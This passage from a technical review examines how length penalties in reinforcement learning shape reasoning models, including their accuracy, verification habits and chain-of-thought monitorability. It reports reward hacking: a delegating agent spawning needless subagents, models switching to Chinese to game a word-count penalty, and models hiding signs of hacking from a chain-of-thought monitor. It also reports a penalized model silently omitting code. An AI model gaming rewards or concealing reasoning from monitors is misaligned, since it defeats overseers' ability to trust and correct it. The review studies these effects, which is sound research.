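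| Correct, 6,000 tokens | 0 | −0.25 | +0.50 | +0.125 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | 0 | −0.25 | −0.50 | −0.375 |
| Wrong, 9,000 tokens | 0 | −0.25 | −0.50 | −0.375 |

During the budget phase, training pushes the model away from the long correct answer as strongly as from the wrong ones. Over both phases, the long answer still comes out slightly ahead. If all four answers were correct and only one exceeded the budget, the long one would average −0.375 over the two phases, so the pressure against long answers is strongest on questions the model always solves.

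Toggle sets the budget for a question at a chosen percentile of the lengths of the model's correct answers to it. The developers estimate the budget once, at the start of training, and do not update it. Toggle stops favoring shorter answers once the correct answers fit within the budget, whereas the Kimi k1.5 reward always penalizes the longest rollout in a group, however short the rollouts have become. If the model has no correct answers to a question at the start, there are no lengths from which to set a budget. The accuracy threshold exempts the question at first, but an implementation needs a rule for setting the budget once the model learns to solve it.

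The developers tested Toggle on Kimi K2 Thinking, an existing reasoning model. It reduced output by 25% to 30% on average with a negligible effect on performance, and the chain of thought contained much less repeated verification and mechanical calculation. When they trained only on mathematics and programming, answers also got shorter on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which test science and general knowledge, with a marginal loss of performance. Wu and colleagues had found a similar transfer, in which long answers spread from hard questions to easy ones.

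This is the closest that Moonshot AI comes to a controlled test of a length term. It compares the model before and after token-efficient training, and a fuller test would add a run with the same amount of training and no budget. Such a run matters because more than half of the shortening that Arora and Zanette saw on MATH500 with a mild penalty also appeared without any penalty. This shortening without a penalty is probably smaller here, because Kimi K2 Thinking had already had reinforcement learning and their models had not.

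Kimi K2.5, whose training included a reward for staying within a token budget, used fewer tokens than Kimi K2 Thinking on six of seven tests. Each entry gives accuracy and average output in thousands of tokens.

| Test | Kimi K2 Thinking | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 94.5%, 30 | 96.1%, 25 | 95.0%, 15 | 93.1%, 16 |
| Harvard-MIT, February 2025 | 89.4%, 35 | 95.4%, 27 | 97.3%, 16 | 92.5%, 19 |
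| Harvard-MIT, November 2025 | 89.2%, 32 | 91.1%, 24 | 94.5%, 15 | 90.2%, 18 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 78.6%, 37 | 81.8%, 36 | 83.1%, 18 | 78.3%, 27 |
| LiveCodeBench | 82.6%, 25 | 85.0%, 18 | 87.4%, 13 | 83.3%, 16 |
| GPQA Diamond | 84.5%, 13 | 87.6%, 14 | 91.9%, 8 | 82.4%, 7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text | 23.9%, 29 | 31.5%, 24 | 38.4%, 13 | 25.1%, 21 |

The reduction averages 16% over the seven tests, and accuracy rose on all of them. The two models differ in their pretraining and in much of their later training, so one can't attribute the whole change to the budget. Kimi K2.5 still wrote about 1.7 times as much as Gemini 3 Pro, which was more accurate on six of the seven tests.

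### Effort settings and thinking modes

A developer can also leave the choice of length to the user. In its announcement *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI said that its model with 2.8 trillion parameters would use maximum thinking effort by default at launch and get low- and high-effort modes later. The abstract of the technical report, also titled *Kimi K3* (2026), mentions reinforcement learning at several levels of reasoning effort. According to the commentary *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, the developers trained nine teacher models, one for each combination of three effort levels and three domains (general, agentic and coding), then trained a single model to reproduce them all.

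Separate teachers could avoid the length-overfitting seen under rigid budgets, because a teacher trained for brevity doesn't have to use a large budget well. Developers would still have to decide which answers to penalize. A low-effort teacher penalized for length whether or not its answers are correct would still learn to guess, and the final model would learn to guess from it in low-effort mode.

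Zhan, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *KAT-V1*, took a different approach with a 40-billion-parameter model from Kwaipilot, a team at the Chinese company Kuaishou. To reduce overthinking, they trained the model to switch automatically between reasoning and answering directly. This puts the decision about length at the start of the answer, before any reasoning can show how hard the question is.

### Steps, tool calls and running time

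An agent that searches the web or runs code incurs costs that a token count misses. Each search takes time, and the results fill the model's context. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) presents a research agent that averages 23 reasoning steps and looks at more than 200 web addresses per task. Its training applies a discount per step, but only to runs that end in a correct answer. Step $i$ of a run with $T$ steps earns

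$$r_i = r\,\gamma^{\,T-i}, \qquad 0<\gamma<1$$

where $r$ is the reward for the outcome. With $\gamma = 0.98$, an illustrative value, the first step earns 0.83 in a correct run of 10 steps and 0.56 in one of 30, while the last step earns the full reward in both. The discount therefore favours early actions that lead quickly to an answer.

Restricting the discount to correct runs matters if failures have a negative reward. If a failure scored −1 and had the same discount, the first step of a failed run would get −0.83 if the run lasted 10 steps but only −0.56 if it lasted 30, so the agent would gain by prolonging failed runs. Leaving failures undiscounted removes that incentive, but, as with any correct-only penalty, it also gives the agent little reason to end a hopeless run.

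The discount depends only on the number of steps, so an agent can think for longer or read more pages in each step without losing reward. This agent searches a lot in each step, averaging almost nine addresses, though its parallel search tool would encourage that even without the discount.

Moonshot AI also reports that a model trained with context management, which lets the agent discard documents it no longer needs, took 30% more iterations and performed better. Extra steps were useful there, which makes it harder to judge whether a discount that discourages them helps or hurts, and Moonshot AI reports no run without the discount. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) argues that most papers on research agents have the same problem, because they present a complete system with many intertwined design choices and readers can't tell which ones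 produced the results.

The reward in *ToolVision* (2026), which trains a model to examine images with tools, subtracts 0.05 for each tool call beyond the sixth, whether or not the answer is right. By the stopping rule for unconditioned penalties, a seventh call is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by at least 5 percentage points. The first six calls carry no penalty, which limits the incentive to give up early. The reward also includes a bonus for using tools, given only if the answer is right and no tool call fails. The bonus is 0.5 on questions where earlier tests showed that tools help a lot, 0.2 where they help a little, and zero elsewhere.

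Other designs compare the agent's calls with a reference list of the calls a task requires. *Advancing SLM Tool-Use Capability using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), on small language models, scales down the reward for correct calls when the agent makes extra ones. A response with no correct calls has no reward to reduce, so this works like a correct-only penalty with partial credit. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), on training a model with more than a hundred billion parameters, pairs each call with its best match on the list and converts the total into a score between −3 and 3. Both extra and missing calls lower the score, so an agent that finds a valid shorter route loses reward.

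*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that an efficiency penalty can improve performance. Its reward includes a score for covering the reference calls. With that score alone, an agent gains by making as many calls as possible, since each one might match. The paper adds a penalty for calls beyond a budget that grows with the number of reference calls. Removing the penalty lowered the combined result on three benchmarks by about 9 points. This is weak evidence about penalties added to a plain right-or-wrong reward, which gives no direct credit for extra length.

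The choice of cost measure also determines what the model economizes on. Kimi K2.5 can split a task among several copies of itself, called subagents, which work in parallel. To limit how long this takes, the developers count critical steps:

$$\text{critical steps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(S^{(t)}_{\text{main}} + \max_i S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}\right)$$

In each stage $t$, the count includes the main agent's steps and those of the slowest subagent. If the main agent takes one step and three subagents take 5, 8 and 20, the stage counts as 21 critical steps, although the agents take 34 in total. A fourth subagent that takes 20 steps or fewer adds nothing to the count. The limit therefore encourages speed but allows total computation to grow.

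Training the main agent to delegate also produced reward hacking. The agent tended to do everything itself, so the developers rewarded it for creating subagents, which gave it a reason to create many of them without dividing the task usefully. To counter this, they added a reward for finished subtasks. They reduced both rewards to zero over the course of training, so that in the end only the quality of the result counted. On broad search tasks, the parallel version was up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent and raised the score from 72.8% to 79.0%.

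When the answer is a program, a developer can reward a short running time. A speed bonus makes sense only for programs that pass their tests, since a program that returns immediately would otherwise earn the largest bonus. The bonus is also only as reliable as the tests, because a program that skips a rare case missing from them would earn more than a slower program that handles it. Reliable tests take a lot of work to build. To check correctness in training Kimi k1.5, its developers had a model write code that generated test cases, and they counted a test case as valid only if at least 7 of 10 known solutions gave matching results on it. A problem entered the training set only if at least 9 of 10 known solutions passed all its tests. Of 1,000 contest problems, 323 qualified.

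## Shortcuts that models still take under correct-only penalties

Under a correct-only length penalty, the reward depends only on whether the verifier marked an answer correct and how many tokens it took, so a model gains from any change that saves tokens and keeps its answer marked correct. Some of these changes are what developers want, but others make the model worse in ways that don't affect the reward.

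Rewarding brevity only in correct answers removes one shortcut, the short wrong answer. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* tested this by training its 1.5B model twice, once with the length reward on correct answers only and once with it on all answers. Rewarding all answers gave lower accuracy and longer outputs. The paper calls the longer outputs a form of reward hacking, but a longer answer never earned a bigger length bonus. Its other explanation, that rewarding short wrong answers weakens the pressure to shorten correct ones, is more plausible.

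### Lucky guesses and flawed reasoning

A verifier that checks only the final answer gives a lucky guess the same score as a careful solution, so a length penalty gives the guess a higher reward if it is shorter. Suppose a group has four correct answers, of which three are careful solutions of 4,000 tokens and one is a guess of 300. Under Arora and Zanette's reward with $\alpha = 0.2$, the careful solutions score 0.87 and the guess scores 0.97. If the guess were replaced by a solution of the same length in which two errors cancel, that solution would also score 0.97.

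At these scores, a shortcut earns as much reward as careful reasoning if it is right 90% as often. With $\alpha = 0.4$, it needs to be right only 79% as often. Blind guesses on hard questions fall far short of that, but shortcuts that usually work can reach it, such as assuming that a pattern in the first few cases continues.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests whether a second model can predict the answer from the question and the chain of thought. A bare guess would often fail this kind of test because the text before it gives the second model little to work with. The title's claim is about outcome rewards in general, though, not length penalties specifically. Models could take this shortcut under a correct-only penalty, but none of the length-penalty experiments above counted how often the brevity bonus went to lucky or badly reasoned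 answers. Removing questions that a model can guess, as the Kimi developers did, makes the shortcut rarer.

A related shortcut is to give up some accuracy for shorter reasoning. *Learning When to Stop* (2025) trains a model that does its intermediate reasoning in internal vectors instead of words. Its length penalty applies only to correct answers and is centred on zero, so short correct answers gain reward and long ones lose it. This was meant to ensure that the model could raise a group's total reward only by improving its accuracy, but the penalty still encouraged the model to shorten its reasoning even when that made it less accurate.

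The centring probably failed because training compares the answers within a group. Subtracting the same amount from every correct answer's reward leaves the gap between short and long answers unchanged, so the model still drifts towards short ones, and the next group has a lower centre. As a remedy, the paper applies the penalty only if the share of correct answers in the group reaches a cutoff. Below the cutoff, it switches to a length reward, which presumably favours longer reasoning. Accuracy can still fall to the cutoff before the penalty stops.

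### Checks that rarely change the answer

Checking an answer always uses tokens but only occasionally changes the result. If skipping a final check lets an error through in 1% of answers, all 16 answers in an unchecked group will be correct 85% of the time. In those groups, a checked answer would differ only in being longer.

Even a very good check can lower a model's expected reward. Suppose a model is right 97% of the time without checking, and a check adds half a standard deviation to the length of an average answer. Under Arora and Zanette's reward with $\alpha = 0.2$, the check lowers the score of a correct answer from 0.900 to about 0.876, so it would have to raise accuracy to about 99.7% to make up for this. A check that raised accuracy to 99% would remove two-thirds of the model's errors but still lower the expected reward, although a hospital or a bank would probably prefer the more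 accurate model.

Arora and Zanette measured how much their 7B model's checking decreased. In its answers to MATH500, they counted words that usually signal verification ("check" or "verify"), backtracking ("wait" or "actually") and exploring another approach ("alternatively"). The table gives the average count per answer. The accuracy figures come from the paper's first version and the counts from a later one.

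| Penalty | Verification | Backtracking | Exploration | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 4.6 | 19.1 | 6.3 | 93.3% |
| $\alpha = 0.05$ | 3.3 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 92.3% |
| $\alpha = 0.1$ | 3.1 | 9.9 | 5.3 | 92.1% |
| $\alpha = 0.2$ | 1.5 | 5.6 | 1.4 | 88.3% |
| $\alpha = 0.4$ | 1.2 | 6.4 | 2.1 | 83.3% |

At the strongest setting, verification fell by 74% and backtracking by 67%, while answers got about 57% shorter. The model therefore cut these behaviours more sharply than the rest of its text, although a keyword count misses checks that don't use the keywords.

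The penalty may not have caused the whole drop, because the baseline is the model before any reinforcement learning and the table has no row for $\alpha = 0$. Training without a penalty also shortened the answers. In the later version of the paper, Arora and Zanette attribute this to their training software, which averaged the update over the length of each response. When they removed the averaging, training without a penalty no longer changed the length.

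Some of the lost checking was plainly wasteful. Before training, the 7B model used more than a page to answer "How much is 1+1?", trying apples, blocks, the number line, Python, Boolean algebra and the Peano axioms and reaching 2 each time. Arora and Zanette's model trained with $\alpha = 0.4$ answered in a few lines. Khullar and Panda's *Reasoning Models Reason Inefficiently* reports that backtracking can help a model reach the correct answer, but that the text can be compressed or restructured.

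The milder penalties fit this view. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the model lost more than half of its backtracking but only one point of accuracy, which is within sampling error for 500 problems with three attempts each. With $\alpha = 0.2$, it lost two-thirds of its verification and five points of accuracy, and with $\alpha = 0.4$ it lost ten points. Past some strength, the penalty probably removes checks that the model needed. This is only a correlation, because a strong penalty also shortens the working itself. A better test would be to make the compressed model check its answers again and see whether its accuracy recovers.

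The training problems and MATH500 are all school or competition mathematics, so a model could stop making a check that matters mainly on unusual questions without lowering its benchmark score much.

Researchers disagree on whether training should preserve a model's checking of its own work. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) deliberately reduces it by penalizing both the amount of reflection and the length of an answer, relative to the correct answers to the same question. If the method counts reflection by particular words, a model might avoid the penalty by rephrasing its checks.

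*Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) penalizes only the tokens after the first correct answer in the chain of thought. The paper reports that the model then verifies its work only when necessary and keeps its original accuracy. Training used only mathematics, but the paper reports the same drop in redundant checking on science questions, commonsense reasoning, code and long documents. Like LC-R1, this method could also teach the model to check less after wrong answers.

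Li and colleagues' SWAP provides the best evidence that it matters which text a penalty removes. It puts most of the penalty on steps that bring the model little closer to the answer. In their tests, a length penalty on the whole answer cut the 1.5B model's average on MATH-500 from 4,777 tokens to 1,534 and its accuracy from 83.4% to 79.5%. SWAP reached almost the same length, 1,597 tokens, with an accuracy of 86.5%, so shortening the answers to about 1,500 tokens didn't have to lower accuracy.

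However, SWAP also rewards progress towards the known answer, and those rewards account for much of the difference. These step rewards must be combined with the correctness reward. When Li and colleagues trained with the step rewards alone, average accuracy over five tests fell from the original model's 47.7% to 45.4%.

### Habits that carry over to other tasks

A model trained to be brief on mathematics may also be brief on tasks where thoroughness matters more. Two researchers looked for such side effects after training Qwen3-4B on about 2,400 mathematics problems with Arora and Zanette's reward. They used the leave-one-out advantage without group normalisation and saw no collapse. Accuracy on the 2025 AIME held up during training, though they sampled only one answer per problem at each checkpoint.

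In one test, the model was given a text of about 2,500 tokens with a single spelling mistake, "independant", and asked how many errors the text contained. Before training, the model recited the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. After 100 training steps with $\alpha = 0.4$, it was right 84% of the time. In half of the wrong cases, it had gone through the text paragraph by paragraph and found no errors.

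Each figure comes from 100 attempts and the drop is about 2.3 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, the test used only one text with one mistake. The baseline was the model before any reinforcement learning, so some of the loss might have occurred even if the training had not included a penalty.

The change in method is more informative than the size of the drop. The model was already working by paragraph at the start of its reasoning, so the penalty had affected its plan as well as its phrasing. It could still check each word, and it went back to doing so when the researchers told it to think step by step.

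The other test used a benchmark of code-refactoring tasks, in which the model had to turn one method of a class into a standalone function, update any code that called it, and return the whole program. The researchers sampled 50 attempts per task from three versions of the model: the original, one trained for 100 steps without a penalty, and one trained for 100 steps at $\alpha = 0.4$ and 60 more at $\alpha = 0.6$.

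Accuracy dropped sharply on two of the tasks. The penalized model wrote the new function correctly and began to copy out the class, but often stopped just before the place where the old method had been, leaving out the remaining methods. None of those methods needed changes in either task. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later method did need an edit, performance recovered fully.

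The researchers think the model makes all the critical changes and stays true to the essence of the task, and is lazy only about copying existing text. The recovery after reordering supports this view, because it shows that the model wasn't skipping difficult work. But a user who replaced the old file with the model's output would lose working code. The researchers also picked these two tasks because the drops were large, so the tests show that such shortcuts occur but not how common they are.

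Two broader checks found smaller changes. On 2,500 requests involving fraud or deception, three penalized models refused tersely more often and with an explanation less often, but their compliance rate barely changed. On 100 real user prompts, enough to detect only large changes, a model judge found no clear difference in hallucination, confusion, tone or amount of information between models trained with and without the penalty.

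A correct-only penalty on the refactoring task would probably have discouraged the omission, because a program with missing methods fails its tests and scores 0. These experiments gave rewards only for mathematics, where there is nothing to copy. Training on a wider mix of tasks should therefore help, if a verifier can mark those tasks reliably.

### Text that the length count misses

A model can also lower its measured length without writing less. MacDermott and colleagues (2025) trained models with a penalty on the number of words. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, report that those models learned to game the reward by reasoning in Chinese. This is probably because written Chinese has no spaces between words, so a counter that splits text at spaces would record a long passage as a single word.

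Lewis-Lim and colleagues don't say whether MacDermott's penalty depended on correctness, so this isn't firm evidence about correct-only designs. But conditioning on correctness wouldn't remove the incentive to switch languages, since a correct answer in Chinese would still get the full brevity bonus. Measuring length in tokens removes most of that incentive, because switching would then increase the bonus only if it reduced the number of tokens, which would actually save computation.

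If a penalty covers only the chain of thought, a model can also avoid it by moving its working into the final answer. Arora and Zanette's formula counts the whole response, so this would not reduce the penalty, but their "1+1" example shows how much working can appear outside the chain of thought. The trained model went through the addition in its reasoning and then repeated the same steps in its answer.

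*Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) describes answers growing when the developers wanted more reasoning. On general tasks, as opposed to mathematics, the model wrote excessively long answers without reasoning more deeply. The paper added two length penalties. One allows a longer response only if the reasoning grows with it. The other applies to the answer text alone:

$$R_{\text{answer}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } l \le L'_{\min} \\ -\lambda l & \text{if } L'_{\min} < l \le L'_{\max} \\ -1 & \text{if } l > L'_{\max} \end{cases}$$

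Here $l$ is the length of the answer text and $\lambda$ sets the penalty per token. The long answers in this paper were not a way to avoid a penalty on reasoning, so models might move reasoning into uncounted text, but this has not been observed. The paper's remedy would also be a poor fit for a developer who wants efficiency, because it ties longer answers to longer reasoning.

Kimi-Researcher's discount per step and Kimi K2.5's count of critical steps have similar gaps, because both leave out some of an agent's work.

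### Which shortcuts a better formula could close

The table sorts these shortcuts by the evidence for them and gives the most promising remedy for each.

| Shortcut | Evidence under correct-only penalties | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Lucky guesses and flawed reasoning | possible, not measured | questions that are hard to guess, or a grader that reads the reasoning |
| Some accuracy given up for brevity | observed | a weaker penalty, or none when the group's accuracy is low |
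| Fewer checks | observed, with uncertain harm | a penalty aimed at unhelpful text, and questions on which checks matter |
| Cruder methods or missing output on other tasks | observed in small tests | training and testing on those tasks |
| A language that a word count undercounts | observed, but perhaps not under a correct-only penalty | counting tokens |
| Working moved to uncounted text | possible | counting the whole response |

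Developers can fix the two counting problems directly and limit the loss of accuracy by adjusting the formula. The other shortcuts are harder to fix, because any formula based only on correctness and length gives the same reward to two answers with the same mark and the same number of tokens. For example, a lucky guess of 300 tokens scores the same as a sound solution of that length.

Comparing answers within a group helps a little. If short answers to a question are often wrong, the group will contain some short failures, and a design such as CARE can then favour longer answers. The comparison does little to preserve a check that prevents an error in one of every thousand answers, because about 98% of groups of 16 rollouts would contain no such error.

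Fixing these rare errors requires changing the training questions. A developer could include problems with a tempting wrong answer, so that a model that skips the check is wrong often enough to affect its reward. Likewise, a reward computed on mathematics problems cannot detect that the model has started leaving methods out of programs.

A grader that reads the reasoning could separate lucky guesses from sound solutions, but the model could learn to exploit that grader too. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) that penalized signs of reward hacking in the chain of thought. The models kept hacking but learned to leave those signs out of their reasoning.

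## Whether shortened reasoning still shows how the answer was reached

Developers and outside researchers read chains of thought to oversee models, often using a monitor, a second model that flags signs of unwanted behaviour in the reasoning. A monitor can only flag what the text contains. Unlike the penalty that Baker and colleagues tested, a length penalty ignores content, but it still penalises every sentence, including ones like "the user seems to want this answer, so I'll give it".

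Including that sentence directly lowers the reward very little. Under Arora and Zanette's reward with $\alpha = 0.2$, adding 20 tokens to a correct answer of average length lowers its score by about 0.0005 if the lengths in the group have a standard deviation of 2,000 tokens. In most of the studies below, the training questions are mathematics or science problems without hints or user preferences, so the model has no such influence to leave out of its reasoning. Any loss of openness would have to come from a general habit of brevity that carries over to other questions.

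According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, Guan and colleagues (2025) suggest that training for efficiency may compress away important reasoning. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) predict that length penalties make reasoning harder to monitor, and confirm this in toy tasks that penalize reasoning above a fixed length. Toy tasks can show that this harm is possible, but not how common it is in models trained on ordinary questions.

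### Mentions of a planted hint

One way to test whether a model's reasoning shows how it reached its answer is to plant a hint and see if the model mentions it. Arora and Zanette gave their 7B models about 5,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with and without a hint such as "A Stanford professor believes that the answer is D". They kept the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer and searched each chain of thought for words such as "Stanford" or "Professor". The faithfulness score is the share of these cases in which a keyword appeared.

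| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.622 |
| $\alpha = 0.05$ | 0.583 |
| $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0.480 |
| $\alpha = 0.2$ | 0.518 |
| $\alpha = 0.4$ | 0.515 |
| Ordinary model without long reasoning | 0.301 |

Arora and Zanette conclude that more compression generally makes a model less faithful, though still more faithful than one that doesn't reason at length. The trend is loose, since the lowest score came at $\alpha = 0.1$ and the two stronger penalties, which shorten answers much more, scored slightly higher. The comparison also includes no model trained with $\alpha = 0$, so some of the drop could come from reinforcement learning on mathematics rather than from the penalty.

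The two researchers who gave a penalized model the spelling test ran a similar hint test on the same trained models, and found that faithfulness rose as the penalty got stronger. They used a stricter definition, in which a judge model classified a chain of thought as faithful only if it used the hint as a reason for the answer. If a model writes that the professor favours D and that it will reason independently, then answers D, the keyword search counts the reasoning as faithful but the judge doesn't.

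The two measures can therefore move in opposite directions. In an invented example, 60 of 100 chains mention the hint before training and 20 openly rely on it, while after training 50 mention it and 35 openly rely on it. The keyword score falls from 0.60 to 0.50, but the stricter score rises from 0.20 to 0.35. A brevity reward could plausibly cause this, because bringing up a hint, setting it aside and working through the problem takes far more text than accepting it. The researchers did not find a convincing explanation for the rise they observed.

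They also checked that the definition was the main source of the disagreement. With a measure that counted any mention, they reproduced Arora and Zanette's scores to within the 95% confidence interval for all but one of the models. They had to try several positions for the hint to do this, because placing it at the start, middle or end of the prompt gave quite different rates. They used the middle for most of their work because it is more common in the literature and changed the model's answer most often. Scores from studies that place their hints differently are therefore hard to compare, even if the studies use the same definition.

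The researchers then trained two more models, Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter model from Nvidia's Nemotron series, with Arora and Zanette's correct-only reward. By the stricter measure, faithfulness rose with both the strength of the penalty and the number of training steps. It also rose roughly in proportion to how much the reasoning had shortened, although they measured shortening on MATH-500 and faithfulness on MMLU.

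Penalized versions of Qwen3-4B were more faithful than the original model even among answers of similar length, which suggests that the penalty does more than make the model pick short answers it could already write. The researchers also calculated how faithful the original model would be if its answers had the same distribution of lengths as the trained model's. For the most heavily penalized model, the difference in length left about 59% of the increase in faithfulness unexplained.

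In a second test, a model read its own earlier reasoning and was asked whether the hint had been a significant input, and whether it could confirm that it had not relied on the hint. Asking both questions cancels out a tendency to answer yes to everything. When the original reasoning had mentioned the hint, the penalized model was more likely than the original model to admit using it. This was also true when the penalized model read the original model's reasoning instead of its own, so the difference doesn't come only from what the two models had written.

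The test includes only answers that switch to the hinted option, and training may change which questions those are. If a penalized model starts following hints more often on questions where it has no preferred answer, and its reasoning mentions those hints, the score rises even though no single answer has become more honest. Faithfulness also peaked at a certain answer length, which stayed about the same after training. The researchers shortened the reasoning no further than about 15% of its original length, so a stronger penalty could push answers below the length where faithfulness peaked.

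A study summarised by NeuronFeed, a news site, suggests the opposite. A monitor's detection rate for misleading hints fell from 69% to 49% in the shortest reasoning of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and from 60% to 48% for the 4-billion-parameter model. This study also controlled for length by deleting random sentences from the full reasoning until it was as short as the compressed reasoning. The compressed reasoning still mentioned the hint far less often than the randomly cut version.

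The two length controls test different things. If a long chain mentions the hint in three sentences and random deletion keeps 30% of the text, at least one mention survives about 66% of the time, so long chains that mention the hint repeatedly do well in this comparison. If the compressed model mentions the hint less often than these randomly cut chains, that suggests it drops mentions of the hint more readily than other text. The two researchers instead compared answers of the same natural length, which shows only that the trained model is more open than the original model was when it happened to write briefly. Both results could hold for the same model, although the NeuronFeed figures are weakly supported because they come from a second-hand summary.

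### Predicting answers to related questions

A chain of thought can leave out no hint and still be a poor guide to the model. Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured how far the reasoning helps someone predict the model's answers to related questions. They trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B-Think on about 2,200 competition problems using GRPO, with three kinds of length pressure:

1. The token cap from *ThinkPrune*, set at 3,000 or 4,000 tokens.
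2. L1, which puts a target length in the prompt and subtracts reward for missing it in either direction, whether or not the answer is correct.
3. The Kimi k1.5 formula, which penalizes long wrong answers but gives no bonus to short ones.

They tested L1 with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, which makes five settings for each model and 15 in all.

The test uses seven sets of decisions, such as predicting from a description of a patient whether she has diabetes. Three other language models act as predictors. Each sees one case and the trained model's answer to it, then guesses the trained model's answer to a similar case, first without the chain of thought and then with it. If the accuracy of these guesses is $a_{\text{no}}$ without the reasoning and $a_{\text{cot}}$ with it, then

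$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{a_{\text{cot}} - a_{\text{no}}}{1 - a_{\text{no}}}$$

For Qwen3-8B before training, accuracy was 68.3% without the reasoning and 77.8% with it. The reasoning therefore added 9.5 of the 31.7 points needed to reach 100%, for a score of 29.8%.

A model doesn't always give the same answer to the same question, so even a perfect chain of thought could not bring the score to 100%. Lewis-Lim and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and calculated the score of an ideal predictor that always guesses the most common one. The table gives this maximum score for the Kimi formula, along with consistency, which is the share of the ten samples that match the most common answer.

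| Model | Training | Faithfulness | Ceiling | Consistency | MATH-500 accuracy and tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | none | 29.8% | 66.4% | 90.9% | 92%, 4,406 |
| | Kimi formula | 33.1% | 67.5% | 90.9% | 91%, 855 |
| Qwen3-4B | none | 32.7% | 64.0% | 89.1% | 89%, 5,497 |
| | Kimi formula | 23.0% | 49.2% | 84.9% | 90%, 893 |
| Olmo3-7B | none | 38.4% | 73.0% | 91.9% | 92%, 5,050 |
| | Kimi formula | 29.7% | 62.3% | 88.8% | 90%, 1,467 |

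The same formula shortened the reasoning of the two Qwen3 models by 65% and 75% on the seven decision tasks and hardly changed their accuracy on MATH-500. However, faithfulness rose slightly on the larger model and fell by almost ten points on the smaller one, a difference that could not be seen from mathematical accuracy alone.

Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. The exceptions were three settings on Qwen3-8B (the Kimi formula, the token cap and the shortest L1 target) and the token cap on Olmo3-7B. Lewis-Lim and colleagues attribute most of the losses to lower consistency. Changes in faithfulness correlated more strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) than with changes in length (0.46).

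They estimate how much of each loss comes from the lower ceiling by assuming that the score would otherwise stay at the same fraction of the ceiling as before. The original Qwen3-4B scored 32.7 against a ceiling of 64.0, or 51%. Training with the Kimi formula lowered the ceiling by 14.8 points, which at 51% would lower the score by 7.6 points, or 80% of the 9.5 points it lost. Lower ceilings account for more than half of the loss in eight of the 11 settings, but for only about a quarter with the two shorter L1 targets on Qwen3-4B, where the reasoning itself seems to have become less informative.

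After L1 training with a target of 1,000 tokens, Olmo3-7B became less predictable on the diabetes task, though its explanations looked the same. Before training, it answered yes for every patient with diabetic glucose levels and no for 99% of the others, and its reasoning named glucose as the deciding factor. After training, it answered yes in 91% of samples for patients with diabetic glucose levels, about half for those with prediabetic levels and a quarter for those with normal levels. Its reasoning still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably. Faithfulness fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

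The reasoning also got worse on pairs of cases that receive different answers, which matter most for this kind of test. Even before training, reading the chain of thought made the predictors 2 to 3 points worse on such pairs. If the reasoning dismisses a patient's genetic risk as minor, for example, a predictor will expect a patient with a higher genetic risk to get the same answer. In 10 of the 15 settings, training made the predictors a further 3 to 8 points worse on these pairs.

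All these comparisons use the model before reinforcement learning as the baseline, and none of the runs used GRPO without length pressure. Training on competition problems without that pressure might also make a model less consistent at judging patients or bank customers. The differences between the three methods are more informative because the methods shared a training setup, but each setting appears to rest on a single training run.

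### Detecting an outside influence

Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured monitorability by planting cues in prompts and testing whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning alone that a cue had changed the answer. In one set of questions, a user wants help with a decision and the prompt reveals the user's views, either in a summary or in material such as emails. The other set has 150 medical exam questions, each with an added sentence that favours a wrong option, for instance by saying that most colleagues believe it is correct.

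The score, from Guan and colleagues, accounts for cued answers that the model would have given without the cue. If a model gives the cued answer 10% of the time without the cue and 40% with it, at least three-quarters of the cued answers given with the cue are due to it. If the monitor flags 60% of all the cued answers given with the cue, its detection rate is 0.60/0.75, or 0.8. The score multiplies this rate by the geometric mean of two others, which are how often the monitor correctly raises no flag with the cue and without it. A monitor that flags everything or nothing therefore scores zero. If the two rates are 0.90 and 0.95, the score in this example is 0.74.

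With cues about the user's views, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below the original model, although some chains of thought were 70% shorter. Even the shortest chains tended to open with the user's profile and relate the answer to it. A model can acknowledge a user's preference in one sentence, so it can still do this after shortening its reasoning a great deal.

Medical cues were harder to detect after heavy compression. The detection score fell by 0.1 or less for most models, but L1 with a target of 512 tokens lowered it by more than 0.2 on all three, including a drop from 0.87 to 0.62 on Qwen3-4B. On Qwen3-8B, the monitor judged that the reasoning had ignored the cue in 40% of the cases where the model gave the cued answer, up from 6%. On Qwen3-4B, the reasoning presented the cue as confirmation of a clinical argument in 37% of these cases, up from 11%. A keyword search would miss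 this change because the cue is still in the text.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that the loss of monitorability correlated with how much the reasoning had shortened relative to the original model (a correlation of 0.68), not with its absolute length. But the 512-token target also lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 89% to 69% for Qwen3-4B and from 92% to 68% for Olmo3-7B, so the poorer monitorability may be one symptom of a model that reasons badly at that length.

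The monitorability score also leaves out how strongly a cue sways the model. The Kimi formula made Olmo3-7B more suggestible. After training, adding the claim that doctors most often choose a certain diagnosis raised the chance of that answer by 0.39, compared with 0.25 before. The increase was only about 0.02 on either Qwen3 model. A monitor may therefore detect a cue's influence as well as before even though the cue sways the model more.

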